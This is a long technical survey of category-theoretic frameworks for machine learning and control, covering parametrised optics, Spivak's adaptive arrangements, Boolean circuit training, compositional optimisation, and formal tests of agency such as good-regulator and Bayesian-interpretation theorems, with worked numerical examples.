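In gradient descent, the reaction reverses the gradient, so an energy of ½x² gives dx/dt = −x. A ball on a spring, with position q and momentum p, has energy ½q² + ½p² in suitable units. The reaction turns the gradient (q, p) into the velocity (p, −q), so the ball oscillates forever. The rate at which energy changes is the dot product of the gradient and the velocity, which is −x² for gradient descent and qp − pq = 0 for the ball.

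So the reaction alone guarantees that energy never rises, which is one of the conditions on a Lyapunov function. This remains true when we couple systems by adding a term to their total energy. The other condition, that the energy has its minimum at the equilibrium, still depends on the numbers. The coupled pair from earlier shows this, because it is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 on the energy

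¼x² + ¼y² − cxy

For c = 1, this energy is −0.5 at (1, 1) and −50 at (10, 10), so the pair can keep lowering it forever. The point (0, 0) is its only minimum exactly when c lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the same limit as before.

### One diagram, two kinds of motion

Spivak develops this idea for discrete time. Each component has an input side and an output side, which are smooth spaces. Let M⁻ and M⁺ be the inputs and outputs of some inner components, and N⁻ and N⁺ those of the larger component that contains them. Spivak's "smooth adaptive arrangement" consists of

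- a space Q of parameters with a response, which turns a gradient into a change of parameter;
- a forward map from Q × M⁺ to N⁺;
- a backward map from Q × M⁺ × N⁻ to M⁻;
- a potential, which is a function from Q × M⁺ × N⁻ to the real numbers.

An arrangement is a parametrised lens with two additions, a potential and a response. The potential is the loss in learning and the potential energy in mechanics. The response contains the learning rate. Arrangements can also nest, so a component built from smaller ones can be part of a larger one.

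To make an arrangement run, Spivak translates it into a polynomial coalgebra. The polynomial lists the outputs and their allowed responses, as it does for dependent lenses. The coalgebra is a set of states with a rule that assigns each state an output and a next state for each allowed response. For example, a turnstile is either locked, when someone can insert a coin or push, or open, when someone can only push, so its polynomial is t² + t. If it is locked, a coin opens it and a push leaves it locked, and if it is open, a push locks it. A closed system has the polynomial t, with one output and one response, so its coalgebra just maps each state to the next.

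The connections between components can also be coalgebras. Each connection then has a state that determines what it currently does, and the signals passing through it determine its next state. A layer that multiplies by 2 can change to multiplying by 1.7 after a training example, as in the earlier calculation. In a dynamic category, which Spivak defined in earlier joint work, all the arrows can change this way, and composition has to respect the changes.

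An arrangement still leaves open what the system should remember. Spivak leaves this choice to an integrator, which specifies the stored state and how a gradient updates it. The configuration integrator stores only the parameters, and the phase integrator stores a momentum as well. Suppose three particles in a row have the positions x₁, x₂ and x₃, with the potential ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½(x₂ − x₃)². We start them at (0, 1, 0) and let the response multiply the gradient by −0.25. If we store only positions, this change goes straight to the positions. If we also store momentum, it goes to the momentum, which we then add to the positions:

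| Step | Positions only | Positions and momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) | (0.56, −0.13, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | (0.70, −0.41, 0.70) |
| 4 | (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | (0.57, −0.13, 0.57) |

When the particles have only positions, they obey a discrete heat equation and level out at 1/3. When they also have momentum, they obey a discrete wave equation, and the middle particle swings past the others and back. Spivak derives both equations for any finite network of such particles. The momentum rule is the momentum optimiser described earlier, with γ = 1. Smaller values of γ act as friction, which allows the optimiser to settle.

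Applying the configuration integrator to a neural network and its loss gives gradient descent, with backpropagation as the backward pass. The same integrator gives Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. In another of Spivak's examples, a predator and its prey share one potential but respond to it with opposite signs, which gives the standard equations for how their populations rise and fall.

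### What the preserved pairing does and doesn't guarantee

On stability, Spivak proves that every step of the phase integrator exactly preserves the symplectic pairing in closed harmonic systems, whose response and potential are both quadratic, such as the particles on springs. For two runs of one particle, with positions and momenta (q, p) and (r, s), the pairing is qs − pr, the signed area of the parallelogram with sides (q, p) and (r, s).

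The order of the updates matters. A particle on a spring of stiffness k has position q and momentum p. Changing the momentum to p − kq and then adding the new momentum to the position preserves the pairing, and with k = 1 the particle returns to its starting state every six steps. If we added the old momentum instead, each step with k = 1 would double areas in the position-momentum plane, and every run would spiral outwards.

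But a region can keep a constant area while stretching in one direction and shrinking in another. With k = 5, runs that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach (−4, −5) and (1, 1) after one step. The pairing is still −4 × 1 − (−5) × 1 = 1, and it stays at 1, while the position in the first run goes 1, −4, 11, −29. For this rule, motion stays bounded from every start only when k is between 0 and 4, but the theorem about the pairing holds whether or not k is in that range. The theorem also rules out convergence, because if all runs approached the resting point, the area between them would shrink to zero.

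Spivak's list of main contributions contains no convergence theorem and no bound on the step size for the configuration integrator, the one used for learning. If we change the response in the three-particle example from −0.25 to −1 and keep the same diagram and integrator, the middle position goes 1, −1, 3, −5 instead of levelling out as temperatures in a metal bar do. Where Spivak's framework overlaps with open energy-driven systems, the two use the same smooth data, but Spivak replaces continuous motion with finite steps. Finite steps make the systems easy to run as programs but reintroduce the problem of choosing a step size.

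The problem becomes more serious as diagrams grow. Spivak can't express a rigid connection between components, only a very stiff potential. In a spring network whose state consists only of positions, the size of the largest safe response is inversely proportional to the stiffness. Making the two springs ten times stiffer lowers it from 2/3 to 1/15, so one stiff part can make a large system unstable at a response that would be safe for the rest.

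A useful bound could still be compositional. Configuration dynamics on springs settle if the size of the response times the greatest curvature of the potential is below 2, and the greatest curvature of a sum of potentials is at most the sum of their greatest curvatures. In the three-particle example, each of the two springs has a greatest curvature of 2, so the total is at most 4 and the dynamics settle for any response smaller than 0.5. The true limit is 2/3, but a modeller can calculate 0.5 without analysing the whole chain. To use this bound, the modeller would have to record the greatest curvature of every potential, which Spivak's definition doesn't require.

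## Whether the unification has produced new results

Describing an old algorithm in a new notation always produces something that didn't exist before, so we need to fix what counts as a result before looking at the evidence. A unification could lead to

- a theorem that nobody knew before;
- an algorithm that nobody had before;
- a measured improvement, such as higher accuracy or a shorter running time;
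- a result carried from one field to another;
- software that is easier to build or check.

A theorem counts for more if it answers a question that people outside the theory were already asking, and a new method counts as an improvement only if it beats a good existing one. We also have to ask whether a result depends on optics, because many results that people credit to "category theory" rely on functors or string diagrams and don't need optics.

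New theorems are easy to find, but Spivak's and Capucci's both recover something familiar. Spivak's main technical result is a translation of lenses into ordinary arrows in any symmetric monoidal category with function types, and he uses it to recover gradient descent. Capucci's theorem recovers Nash equilibria as the strategies that are among their own best replies.

### Training Boolean circuits directly

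The best candidate for a new algorithm concerns Boolean circuits. Engineers who want a cheap, fast circuit often train a neural network with real numbers and then extract a circuit from it. Wilson and Zanasi (2021), in *Reverse Derivative Ascent*, train the circuit itself. Each step marks the output bits that are wrong, sends the marks through the circuit's backward map, and flips every parameter bit that receives a 1. They reported these accuracies:

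| Task | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two species of iris | Lookup table | 98.0% |
| Three species of iris | Lookup table | 73.3% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | Learned mask | 99.2% |

The iris data contain four measurements of each flower, and Wilson and Zanasi reduced each to one bit, high or low. The lookup table has one entry for each of the 16 combinations. The backward map sends a response only to the entry that the model has just read. The step flips that entry if it was wrong and otherwise leaves it alone, so the algorithm stores the latest label it has seen for each combination. One could write the same program in a few lines without a derivative. The 98 percent therefore measures how well the 16 combinations separate two species. Wilson and Zanasi blame the same coarse reduction for the drop to 73.3 percent, because the second and third species overlap.

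The model for handwritten digits is less trivial. It lays a learned mask over the image and outputs "1" if fewer than a quarter of the mask's pixels coincide with ink. Wilson and Zanasi computed its derivative by brute force, flipping each bit in turn and checking whether the output changed, rather than by composing the derivatives of its gates. They took the underlying definition of a Boolean derivative from earlier work. This model's accuracy, the highest in the table, is therefore not evidence for the compositional method.

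Wilson and Zanasi needed the brute-force method because composing derivatives works only for "safe" circuits, in which no AND gate receives both its inputs from the same original input. Copying a bit is safe, and so is an AND gate, but sending both copies of a bit into an AND gate is not. That circuit returns the bit x unchanged, so its backward map should return a response v unchanged. Composing the two backward maps instead gives xv + xv, which is always 0 in arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0. Every Boolean circuit has a safe equivalent, but their prototype could not yet find it. They acknowledge that composing safe circuits can produce an unsafe one, and that Boolean circuits therefore don't form a reverse derivative category. Cruttwell and colleagues avoid the problem by using polynomials, for which x² and x are different arrows.

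The algorithm can also fail on very small models. Suppose the output is p + q modulo 2, both bits are 0 and the correct answer is 1. Flipping either bit alone would correct the output, so both receive a 1 and both flip. The output is still 0, and the next step flips both bits back. Wilson and Zanasi note that finding conditions for convergence would require an explicit loss function, which their method lacks.

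An earlier method for binary networks had reached 99.13 percent on all ten digits, and they called the comparison with their two-digit result "apples-to-oranges". They left the full problem to future work. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues took the indirect approach further by training networks of logic gates on all ten digits. They replaced each gate with a real-valued approximation during training.

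Wilson and Zanasi produced a new algorithm and extended gradient training from calculus to circuits. However, the credit belongs to reverse derivative categories, because the algorithm was described as a parametrised lens only later.

### Recombining the parts of a learning system

In 2021, the Python library of Cruttwell and colleagues matched but did not exceed the accuracy of Keras, and their account of the experiments includes no comparison of speed or memory. The library makes models short to write. A layer is three components joined in sequence (multiply by weights, add a bias, apply a nonlinear function), and joining two layers gives a larger network along with its backward pass. But anyone adding a new kind of component must supply both the function and its reverse derivative, as users of existing libraries do when they define a custom operation.

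Treating the loss, the optimiser and the model as interchangeable parts can also reveal untried combinations. Cruttwell and colleagues noticed one in deep dreaming, which usually raises the score of a chosen class. They thought cross-entropy was a more natural choice but found no published example that used it.

The two losses push the score upwards with different strengths. Raising the score directly gives a constant strength of 1, while cross-entropy gives 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the class. With two classes, the cross-entropy strength is 0.5 when their scores are equal and about 0.02 when the chosen class leads by 4. Under cross-entropy, the picture therefore almost stops changing when the network is confident.

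This is a modest example of the kind of suggestion one would hope for from a unification, and Cruttwell and colleagues did not test it. Researchers were already using the gradient of cross-entropy to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a classifier, so the combination was new only in being called deep dreaming.

The unification has produced even fewer new results in reinforcement learning. Every method that Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto fit into their scheme was already known, including Q-learning, which dates from 1989.

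### Categorical deep learning

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues made the most ambitious claim in a 2024 position paper, *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*. They wanted to derive the structure of a network from the structure of its task. A simple case shows how this can work. Let a layer take two numbers and return two:

(x, y) ↦ (ax + by, cx + dy)

Suppose a layer maps (x, y) to (ax + by, cx + dy), and swapping the inputs must swap the outputs. Feeding in (y, x) gives (ay + bx, cy + dx), which must equal (cx + dy, ax + by). So c = b and d = a, which leaves two shared weights instead of four. Researchers in geometric deep learning had already derived weight sharing from symmetries in this way. Gavranović and colleagues replace the symmetries with a more general algebraic structure called a monad, which can also describe irreversible operations, such as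 adding an item to a list.

This work uses a different kind of category theory from optics. It uses the Para construction for the weights, but the derivation above concerns only the forward map, so it needs no backward map or optic. The position paper contains arguments and derivations but no experiments.

Several later papers build on the idea. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) extends it from symmetries to logic. A swap can be reversed, but "A and B" cannot, because if it is false we don't know which of the two is false. The paper therefore uses a different monad, which builds logical formulas. *From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* (2026) derives a matching system of logic from a family of architectures and aims to prove that the logic is sound for them. Its stated scope is narrow, since the logic is not meant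 to describe an entire transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) comes closer to an empirical follow-up, since it includes an implementation. It concerns loops in a space with holes. If a and b are loops round two different holes, the word ab means going round a and then b. The construction assigns a small parametrised network to each basic loop and builds the network for a word by joining the networks for its letters. Composition is therefore built into the architecture rather than learned in training. The construction uses Para and not lenses, so any resulting gain in accuracy would be evidence for functors into parametrised maps.

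### Results from neighbouring theories

The clearest practical results come from work that uses category theory without optics. *A Compositional Framework for First-Order Optimization* (Hanks, Klawonn and colleagues, 2024) studies large optimisation problems built from smaller ones that share variables. Suppose one part of a problem is to minimise (x − 1)² and another is to minimise (x − 5)². The two gradients, 2(x − 1) and 2(x − 5), can be computed separately and then added to give the gradient of the whole problem, which is zero at x = 3. Hanks and colleagues prove that, for several standard methods, joining the problems and then building a solver gives the same algorithm as building a solver for each problem and then joining the solvers. The solution procedure can therefore follow the structure of the problem automatically.

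They also found a new condition under which such a decomposition works, and showed that the problem of sending goods through a network at minimum cost satisfies it. In their 2024 experiments on hierarchical networks, an algorithm that followed the hierarchy outperformed the standard decomposition. These results meet the criteria for a theorem and a measured improvement. The work uses operads, which describe how to combine several systems into a larger one.

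*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) computes the best expected reward in a Markov decision process built from components. This is difficult because it involves taking a maximum, which also prevented value iteration from being a single optic. Suppose a robot can leave a room by the left door with a reward of 5 or by the right door with a reward of 3. Within the room alone, the left door is better. But if what follows is worth 0 on the left and 10 on the right, the totals are 5 and 13. The checker must therefore keep the results of both strategies until it has the values of what follows each door.

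The method uses a category of open decision processes with wires that can loop back, again without optics, and was reported in 2023 to speed up checking. Keeping every strategy becomes computationally demanding as components grow, so a 2024 follow-up by Watanabe and colleagues approximates the set of best trade-offs instead.

Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2022), in *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, treat decision processes as the objects of a category and glue them along the parts they share, such as a doorway between two rooms. They prove general results about the composite tasks and bring safety requirements and symmetries into the same framework. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto instead treat a decision process as an arrow, so the two constructions are largely different, though both theories deal with the same subject and are called compositional.

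In *Rethinking AI*, Mahadevan (2026) gives an example from outside control and gradient-based learning. Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no method of sorting points into clusters can meet three reasonable conditions. The clusters should not change if all distances double, every grouping should be the result for some set of distances, and the clusters should not change if each one is tightened and moved away from the others. Mahadevan reports that Carlsson and Mémoli resolved the problem in 2013 by treating clustering as a functor. Kleinberg's theorem still holds, but they replaced his conditions with a requirement that the clustering respect certain maps between sets of points. This change led to a usable algorithm, so it was more than a change of notation.

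### The case that it is only redescription

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object that the ones about optics mostly redescribe what people already knew. In *Evil* (Magnus, 2024), a discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, the category theorist Cole Comfort predicted more broadly that most category theory research will "produce nothing of any concrete value for a very long time". John Baez replied that applied category theorists were already working on AI systems, quantum technologies and software for modelling epidemics. His own example, the epidemic software, represents stocks and flows of people and doesn't depend on optics.

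Rémy Tuyéras, who co-wrote *Backprop as Functor*, argued in the same discussion that if people in the target field don't want to learn the new language, its developers have to turn it into software, benchmark it and show that it performs better than any other. Matching Keras on handwritten digits does not meet that standard. David Michael Roberts, a pure mathematician, wrote in *Category Theory is Being Co-Opted* (Baez, 2025) that applied category theory will either deliver value to people who care only about their own problems or remain an intellectual curiosity.

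Automatic differentiation makes the objection more specific. Programs that compute derivatives by composing the derivatives of their parts existed long before anyone described them as lenses. Their developers have also solved problems that the basic theory of lenses does not address, such as when to store an intermediate value and when to recompute it. An engineer has little reason to switch to a lens library that requires the same forward and backward functions and returns the same gradients.

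The lack of predictions is a harder objection to answer. A physical theory that unifies two forces usually makes a prediction about an experiment nobody has done. The parametrised optic doesn't predict which optimiser will work best, how large a step can safely be, or whether a new architecture will generalise. Its theorems establish that if the parts are correct, the whole is the composite of the parts, and engineers were already relying on this for gradients.

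### Three replies

Defenders can reply that organising knowledge is itself useful. In the 2025 discussion, Michael Shulman describes category theory as a way to organise mathematics from the top down. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to organise methods that adapt a large trained model by adjusting relatively few numbers. It treats each method as a reparametrisation, a map from a small set of adjustable numbers to the model's weights. The forward map determines which weights the method can reach, and the backward map and learning rates determine how it moves among them.

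A single weight w = ab, with a and b adjustable, shows why both matter. Suppose the gradient for w is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01:

| a | b | w before | w after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.87 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.63 | −0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows start from the same weight, but the weight moves almost three times as far in the second because the size of the change is roughly proportional to a² + b². In the third row, a and b never move, although other values could produce a better weight. What a method learns therefore depends on more than what it can express.

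The classification also shows differences that might be lost in a verbal summary. GaLore and Flora both use a compressed form of the gradient information, but in Flora an optimiser acts on all the weights after decompression, so the update can leave the smaller space defined by the compression. This useful distinction follows from a careful application of the chain rule. The lens notation makes the calculation systematic, but a specialist could do it without the notation.

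*Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) makes a similar argument using monoidal categories instead of optics. A program can interpret one description of a model as a mathematical function, a graph to rearrange, or a list of instructions for a computer. This would help programmers keep several versions of a model consistent.

The second reply is correct-by-construction software. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics is designing a language in which every program is an optic and one can't write a program whose types don't fit. If the language gives weights and gradients different types, it could reject the mistake, described earlier, of running two gradient-descent lenses in sequence. It could not reject a learning rate that makes training diverge. The benefit is real but limited, and measuring it would require comparing how many errors programmers make with and without the language.

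The defenders' third reply is that the framework applies beyond calculus, and this is where the Boolean circuits help them most. The axioms give a method for training a circuit directly, which ordinary calculus does not. But the same example also weakens the reply. The axioms guarantee that derivatives compose, but the model p + q shows that following those derivatives may not improve anything. A new setting is therefore valuable only once someone finds a model there that learns well.

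### Which criteria are met

The answer depends heavily on whether we count only optics or include the neighbouring theories:

| Criterion | Optics and lenses | Other category theory |
|---|---|---|
| New theorem | Yes, mostly about the framework itself | Yes, including a condition for decomposing optimisation problems |
| New algorithm | No clear case | Yes, for Boolean circuits and network flows |
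| Measured improvement | No clear case | Yes, for network flows and model checking |
| Result carried across fields | Partly, through shared definitions | Yes, gradient training for circuits |
| Easier software | Plausible but unmeasured | Partly, through solvers that follow a problem's structure |

Given the left-hand column, the successes in the right-hand column are not evidence for the parametrised optic. Hanks and colleagues and Watanabe and colleagues obtained their improvements by choosing a narrow class of problems and recording the quantities that the solution needed, such as gradients for shared variables or rewards for each exit. The optics programme, by contrast, has usually sought a form that covers more systems and records less about each. The left-hand column does not show that optics are useless, because a common language can take decades to prove useful and its benefits are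 hard to trace.

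## Whether a parametrised optic is a model of an agent

The claim that categorical cybernetics is a general mathematics of goal-directed systems needs an argument of its own, because the theorems about optics hold whether or not the systems are agents. The literature suggests an argument with three premises:

1. An agent is a system that feedback steers towards something.
2. One can write every such system as a parametrised optic with a controller on its port.
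3. Systems that share a form share a theory.

If a parametrised optic is a model of an agent, the theory of parametrised optics is a theory of agency. Capucci and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that attaching parameters to an optic represents "agency being exerted" on a system.

The first premise has some support from outside the programme. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, explain agency through hierarchical structure, control and goal-directedness. But as their title indicates, they are interested in control from within. A thermostat's owner chooses the temperature and a programmer chooses a network's loss, so feedback steers both systems towards goals set from outside. The premise may therefore count too many things as agents.

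The second premise is easy to grant for systems that move in separate steps, because the form demands so little of them.

The third premise holds for some theorems and fails for others. A bank balance and a colony of bacteria that both grow by 5 percent per period obey the same equation, and whatever follows from the equation is true of both, but only the bacteria are alive. Similarly, every theorem about composing optics can hold for both agents and other systems, and those theorems may still leave out what makes something an agent.

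### A thermostat, a learner and a ball

Suppose a room warms one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below, turns it off at 22 or above, and leaves it unchanged at 21. The room is a parametrised optic. Its forward map takes the heater setting from the parameter port, computes the new temperature and saves a copy. Its backward map sends the copy through the port to the thermostat. If the heater is on at 20 degrees, the temperature goes 21, 22, 21, 20 and then repeats.

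A learner can adjust a single number p towards a correct answer t by gradient descent on ½(p − t)². With a learning rate of 0.5, its error halves at every step.

The last example is a ball that rolls through thick syrup into a valley of the same shape, with its lowest point at t. The syrup makes the ball's speed proportional to the slope. If we look at the ball at suitable intervals, its distance from t also halves each time.

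| System | Into the port | Out of the port | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heater setting | Temperature | The thermostat |
| Learner | Current guess p | Gradient, p − t | The optimiser |
| Ball | Position p | Slope, p − t | Gravity and syrup |

The thermostat fits the diagram well, since the controller is a separate device on the wall. In the ball's diagram, the controller is gravity and syrup, and few people would say that gravity and syrup are trying to get the ball to the bottom. But we can't reject this diagram and keep the learner's diagram, because the two differ only in their labels.

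With a neural network, it is unclear which part is the agent. Capucci and colleagues introduce the optimiser as the controller, which suggests that the optimiser is the agent. But they also describe the two networks in a GAN as agents that receive the same training signal and apply different update rules internally, which places each optimiser inside an agent.

Once the network has learned to play chess, the optimiser is gone and the weights are fixed. The parameter port is then closed, yet this is when the network plays to win. In a diagram of the chess game, the network would sit on top and supply the moves. The formalism allows the same network to be the system under control in the training diagram and the controller in the chess diagram.

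### Agency as a property of the model

Capucci and colleagues accept this consequence. In the footnote mentioned at the start, they remark that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. Their reason is that every arrow in the category of parametrised maps is also an arrow in the original category, arranged differently. We can draw the multiplication wx as a layer that takes the input x and has a weight w on its port, or as a function with two ordinary inputs and no port, and the outputs are the same. If we likewise draw the heater setting as an ordinary input to the room, the room and the thermostat are two coupled processes, neither of which controls the other.

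This makes the second premise true but nearly empty. If we can always draw a port, we learn nothing about the system from finding one in a diagram.

The position resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we ignore how a system works physically and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But Dennett's stance comes with a test. As Biehl and Virgo (2022) summarise it in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, we should take the stance if it predicts the system's behaviour better than the laws governing its physical parts do. We can often predict a chess program's next move by looking for a good move, even if we know none of its weights. Saying that the ball wants to reach the bottom predicts nothing that we couldn't predict from the slope. So for Dennett the observer chooses the stance, but whether it is a good choice depends partly on the system.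 Drawing a parameter port makes no prediction, so it can't prove to be a bad choice in this way.

### St. Clere Smithe's cybernetic systems

Other theories place conditions on the system itself. In *Cyber Kittens*, St. Clere Smithe defines a cybernetic system by three things:

- a game with a fitness function, which ranks the results of strategies in each context;
- a dynamical realisation, which is a system that runs in time with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, and a rule that turns each context of the game into surroundings that also run in time;
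- a coherence condition, which requires that in every context the running system has a resting point that maximises fitness, as judged against an equilibrium of the game.

Suppose the fitness of a number x is −½x², so the best choice is 0. A system that halves x at each step rests at 0 and meets the condition. A system that adds 1 at each step never rests, so it fails. A system that halves x and then adds 1 rests at 2, where the fitness is only −2, so it should fail too. But the published inequality only requires the resting point to be no fitter than the equilibrium, so this system satisfies it. This is probably a slip, since the text specifies a "fitness-maximising" fixed point.

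Even with the inequality reversed, the condition requires only that a resting point exist, not that the system reach it. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 2.5 therefore passes, although it diverges from every start except 0. The ball also passes. Yet the condition is strict enough to exclude our thermostat, at least if a resting point has to be a single state, because the temperature never stops changing.

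St. Clere Smithe states two theorems about which systems count as cybernetic. Both concern models built from inference games on finite-dimensional real spaces. The free-energy framework, which explains perception and action in the brain as approximate Bayesian inference, gives a category of cybernetic systems if the random processes have high-precision Gaussian noise. Deep variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress data and to generate similar data, also give one if the distributions belong to the exponential family, a broader class that includes the Gaussian. St. Clere Smithe omits the proofs and calls the definitions preliminary.

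### Beliefs that obey Bayes' theorem

Biehl and Virgo replace Dennett's predictive test with a test of consistency. They start with a machine that has an internal state, updates it when an input arrives, and produces an output that depends only on the state. If the updates aren't random, the machine is a lens whose forward map takes the state to the output and whose backward map uses the input to update the state. They then compare the machine with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world and has to infer it from signals.

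An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the POMDP. It is consistent if

- after every input that the model allows, the belief assigned to the new internal state is the one that Bayes' theorem gives;
- the output is always the best action for the current belief.

Biehl and Virgo prove that, under these conditions, the beliefs follow the standard update rule for POMDPs, so the machine's outputs are an optimal policy. They define an agent as the machine and the POMDP together.

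They give an example based on a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Suppose m = 0, so the machine is certain of hidden state 2, and it takes action 1. In the model, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2. The machine receives signal 1, which has probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of hidden state 1:

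(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25

The machine's update formula also gives 0.25. A machine that moved to 0.3 would fail under this interpretation. A machine that moved to 0.25 and then repeated action 1 would also fail, because action 2 is best whenever m is at least 0.1188.

The test concerns only the machine, so the machine's beliefs can be false as long as it updates them correctly and acts on them optimally. The rewards are part of the interpretation and the machine never receives them, so here too the modeller supplies the goal. The updates must be exact, which excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' theorem. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these assumptions for precision, not because they are realistic for living organisms.

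### Controllers that track their environment

Control theory has its own results about what a successful controller must contain. According to the internal model principle, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a model of whatever causes them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind one version of it:

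1. The environment runs by itself and affects the plant. The plant and the controller affect each other, and the controller sees the plant's full state.
2. From every starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller's next state doesn't depend on the plant.
4. From then on, the environment's state determines the states of the plant and the controller.

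Here a controller models a system if each system state corresponds to a controller state, every controller state corresponds to at least one system state, and the correspondence still holds after each step. The first three assumptions imply that the controller, once it has settled, models the whole system, including itself. All four together imply that it models the environment. Baltieri and colleagues prove that whenever one system without inputs models another, an observer can interpret the first system's states as beliefs that update consistently. Each belief is a set of possibilities, without probabilities.

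For example, a controller might have to keep a street lamp on only at night. It sets itself once by looking at the street, then switches the lamp every twelve hours without looking again. A week has 14 half-days, and "on" corresponds to the seven nights, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that it is one of those nights. The example also illustrates two limits that Baltieri and colleagues point out. The beliefs attached to different controller states never overlap, and observations play no part in updating them.

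Our thermostat doesn't meet the third assumption because, when the heater is on, the next setting depends on whether the thermostat reads 21 or 22. Baltieri and colleagues make the same point about controllers that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin. They also find the fourth assumption hard to motivate.

### Good regulators

Ashby, who built the homeostat, and Roger Conant claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem shows less than this, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different version with far weaker assumptions. (Capucci is a co-author of both 2025 papers, so these conditions come partly from within the programme.)

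The agent and the environment are deterministic machines that run in discrete steps. The agent sends actions and receives sensor readings, which needn't reveal the environment's full state. An observer chooses a good set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside.

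For the thermostat, let the good set contain all combinations with a temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The cycle described earlier gives a regulating set of four combinations:

| Heater | Temperatures in the regulating set | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20, 21 | "It is 20 or 21 degrees" |
| Off | 21, 22 | "It is 21 or 22 degrees" |

By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs and goals to it that meet three conditions. The beliefs must update consistently, they must always imply that the goal is met, and at least one state must have a belief that isn't contradictory. The belief for an agent state is the set of environment states that the regulating set pairs with that state, as in the table. The good set gives the goals in the same way.

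Suppose the heater is on and the thermostat reads 22. Someone who understood the room would conclude that its temperature is exactly 22 degrees. The thermostat turns the heater off, and its belief becomes "21 or 22". This is less precise, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information as long as its new belief doesn't exclude anything that is still possible.

If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one to cool. Wherever the temperature starts, it eventually rises or falls without limit. No regulating set exists between 19 and 25 degrees, so this thermostat fails the test, although its diagram as a parametrised optic is the same as before. The result still depends on the goal the observer chooses. If the thermostat is meant to keep the room at 30 degrees or above, it passes, because a hot room with the heater on stays hot.

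The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its only belief, that everything is within the regulating set, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They expect many interesting systems to fall between the two but give no measure of how trivial a model is.

### How much the tests exclude

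Unlike parametrised optics, each of these theories has a condition that some systems fail. But how many systems fail it depends on how freely the observer can choose the goal and the model.

If the POMDP can be chosen freely, Biehl and Virgo's test excludes very little. For any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs, one can choose a POMDP whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state, and whose reward is 1 for the action the machine takes in that state and 0 for any other. Under this interpretation, the machine is always certain of the hidden state, updates its belief correctly and acts optimally. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a related result about behaviour alone. A way of behaving is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some environment and some definition of success. By that criterion, the backwards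 thermostat counts as an agent, but a poker player who bluffs at random doesn't. McGregor and colleagues doubt that one can separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

Fixing the goal helps, but it doesn't distinguish the learner from the ball. Let the good set contain the cases where p is within 1 of t, and let t be the unknown state of the environment. Since the distance halves at every step, the good set is also a regulating set. A learner whose guess is 5 then has the belief that the correct answer lies between 4 and 6, and a ball at position 5 has the same belief about the bottom of the valley. If the observer instead treats t as known, both models become as trivial as the doorstop's. The two systems have the same dynamics, so no test based only on dynamics can tell them apart.

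The good-regulator test also doesn't require the agent to do well from most starting points. The learner passes even with a learning rate of 2.5, because the cases where p already equals t form a regulating set. The second assumption of the internal model principle is stricter. It requires the system to reach its target from every starting point, which rules out the learner at this learning rate.

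Virgo and colleagues suggest using biology to limit the observer's freedom. The good set could contain the states in which the system still exists, so that an organism's goal would be to stay alive. A stone would also meet this criterion, although its model would be trivial. Another option, mentioned by Biehl and Virgo, is a definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that takes into account how a system came to be. This could distinguish the learner from the ball, because a programmer chose the learner's rule to reduce its error, while nobody chose the law of gravity to get balls to the bottom of valleys.

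## The research groups and their software

Much of the work on parametrised optics comes from the computer science department at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. The university set up its Mathematically Structured Programming group on 1 July 2008, according to the group's *People* page. Gavranović was working there on categorical machine learning by 2019, and Hedges and Capucci moved to Glasgow in 2020, as Capucci recalls. In 2021 the three of them and Eigil Rischel published the founding paper.

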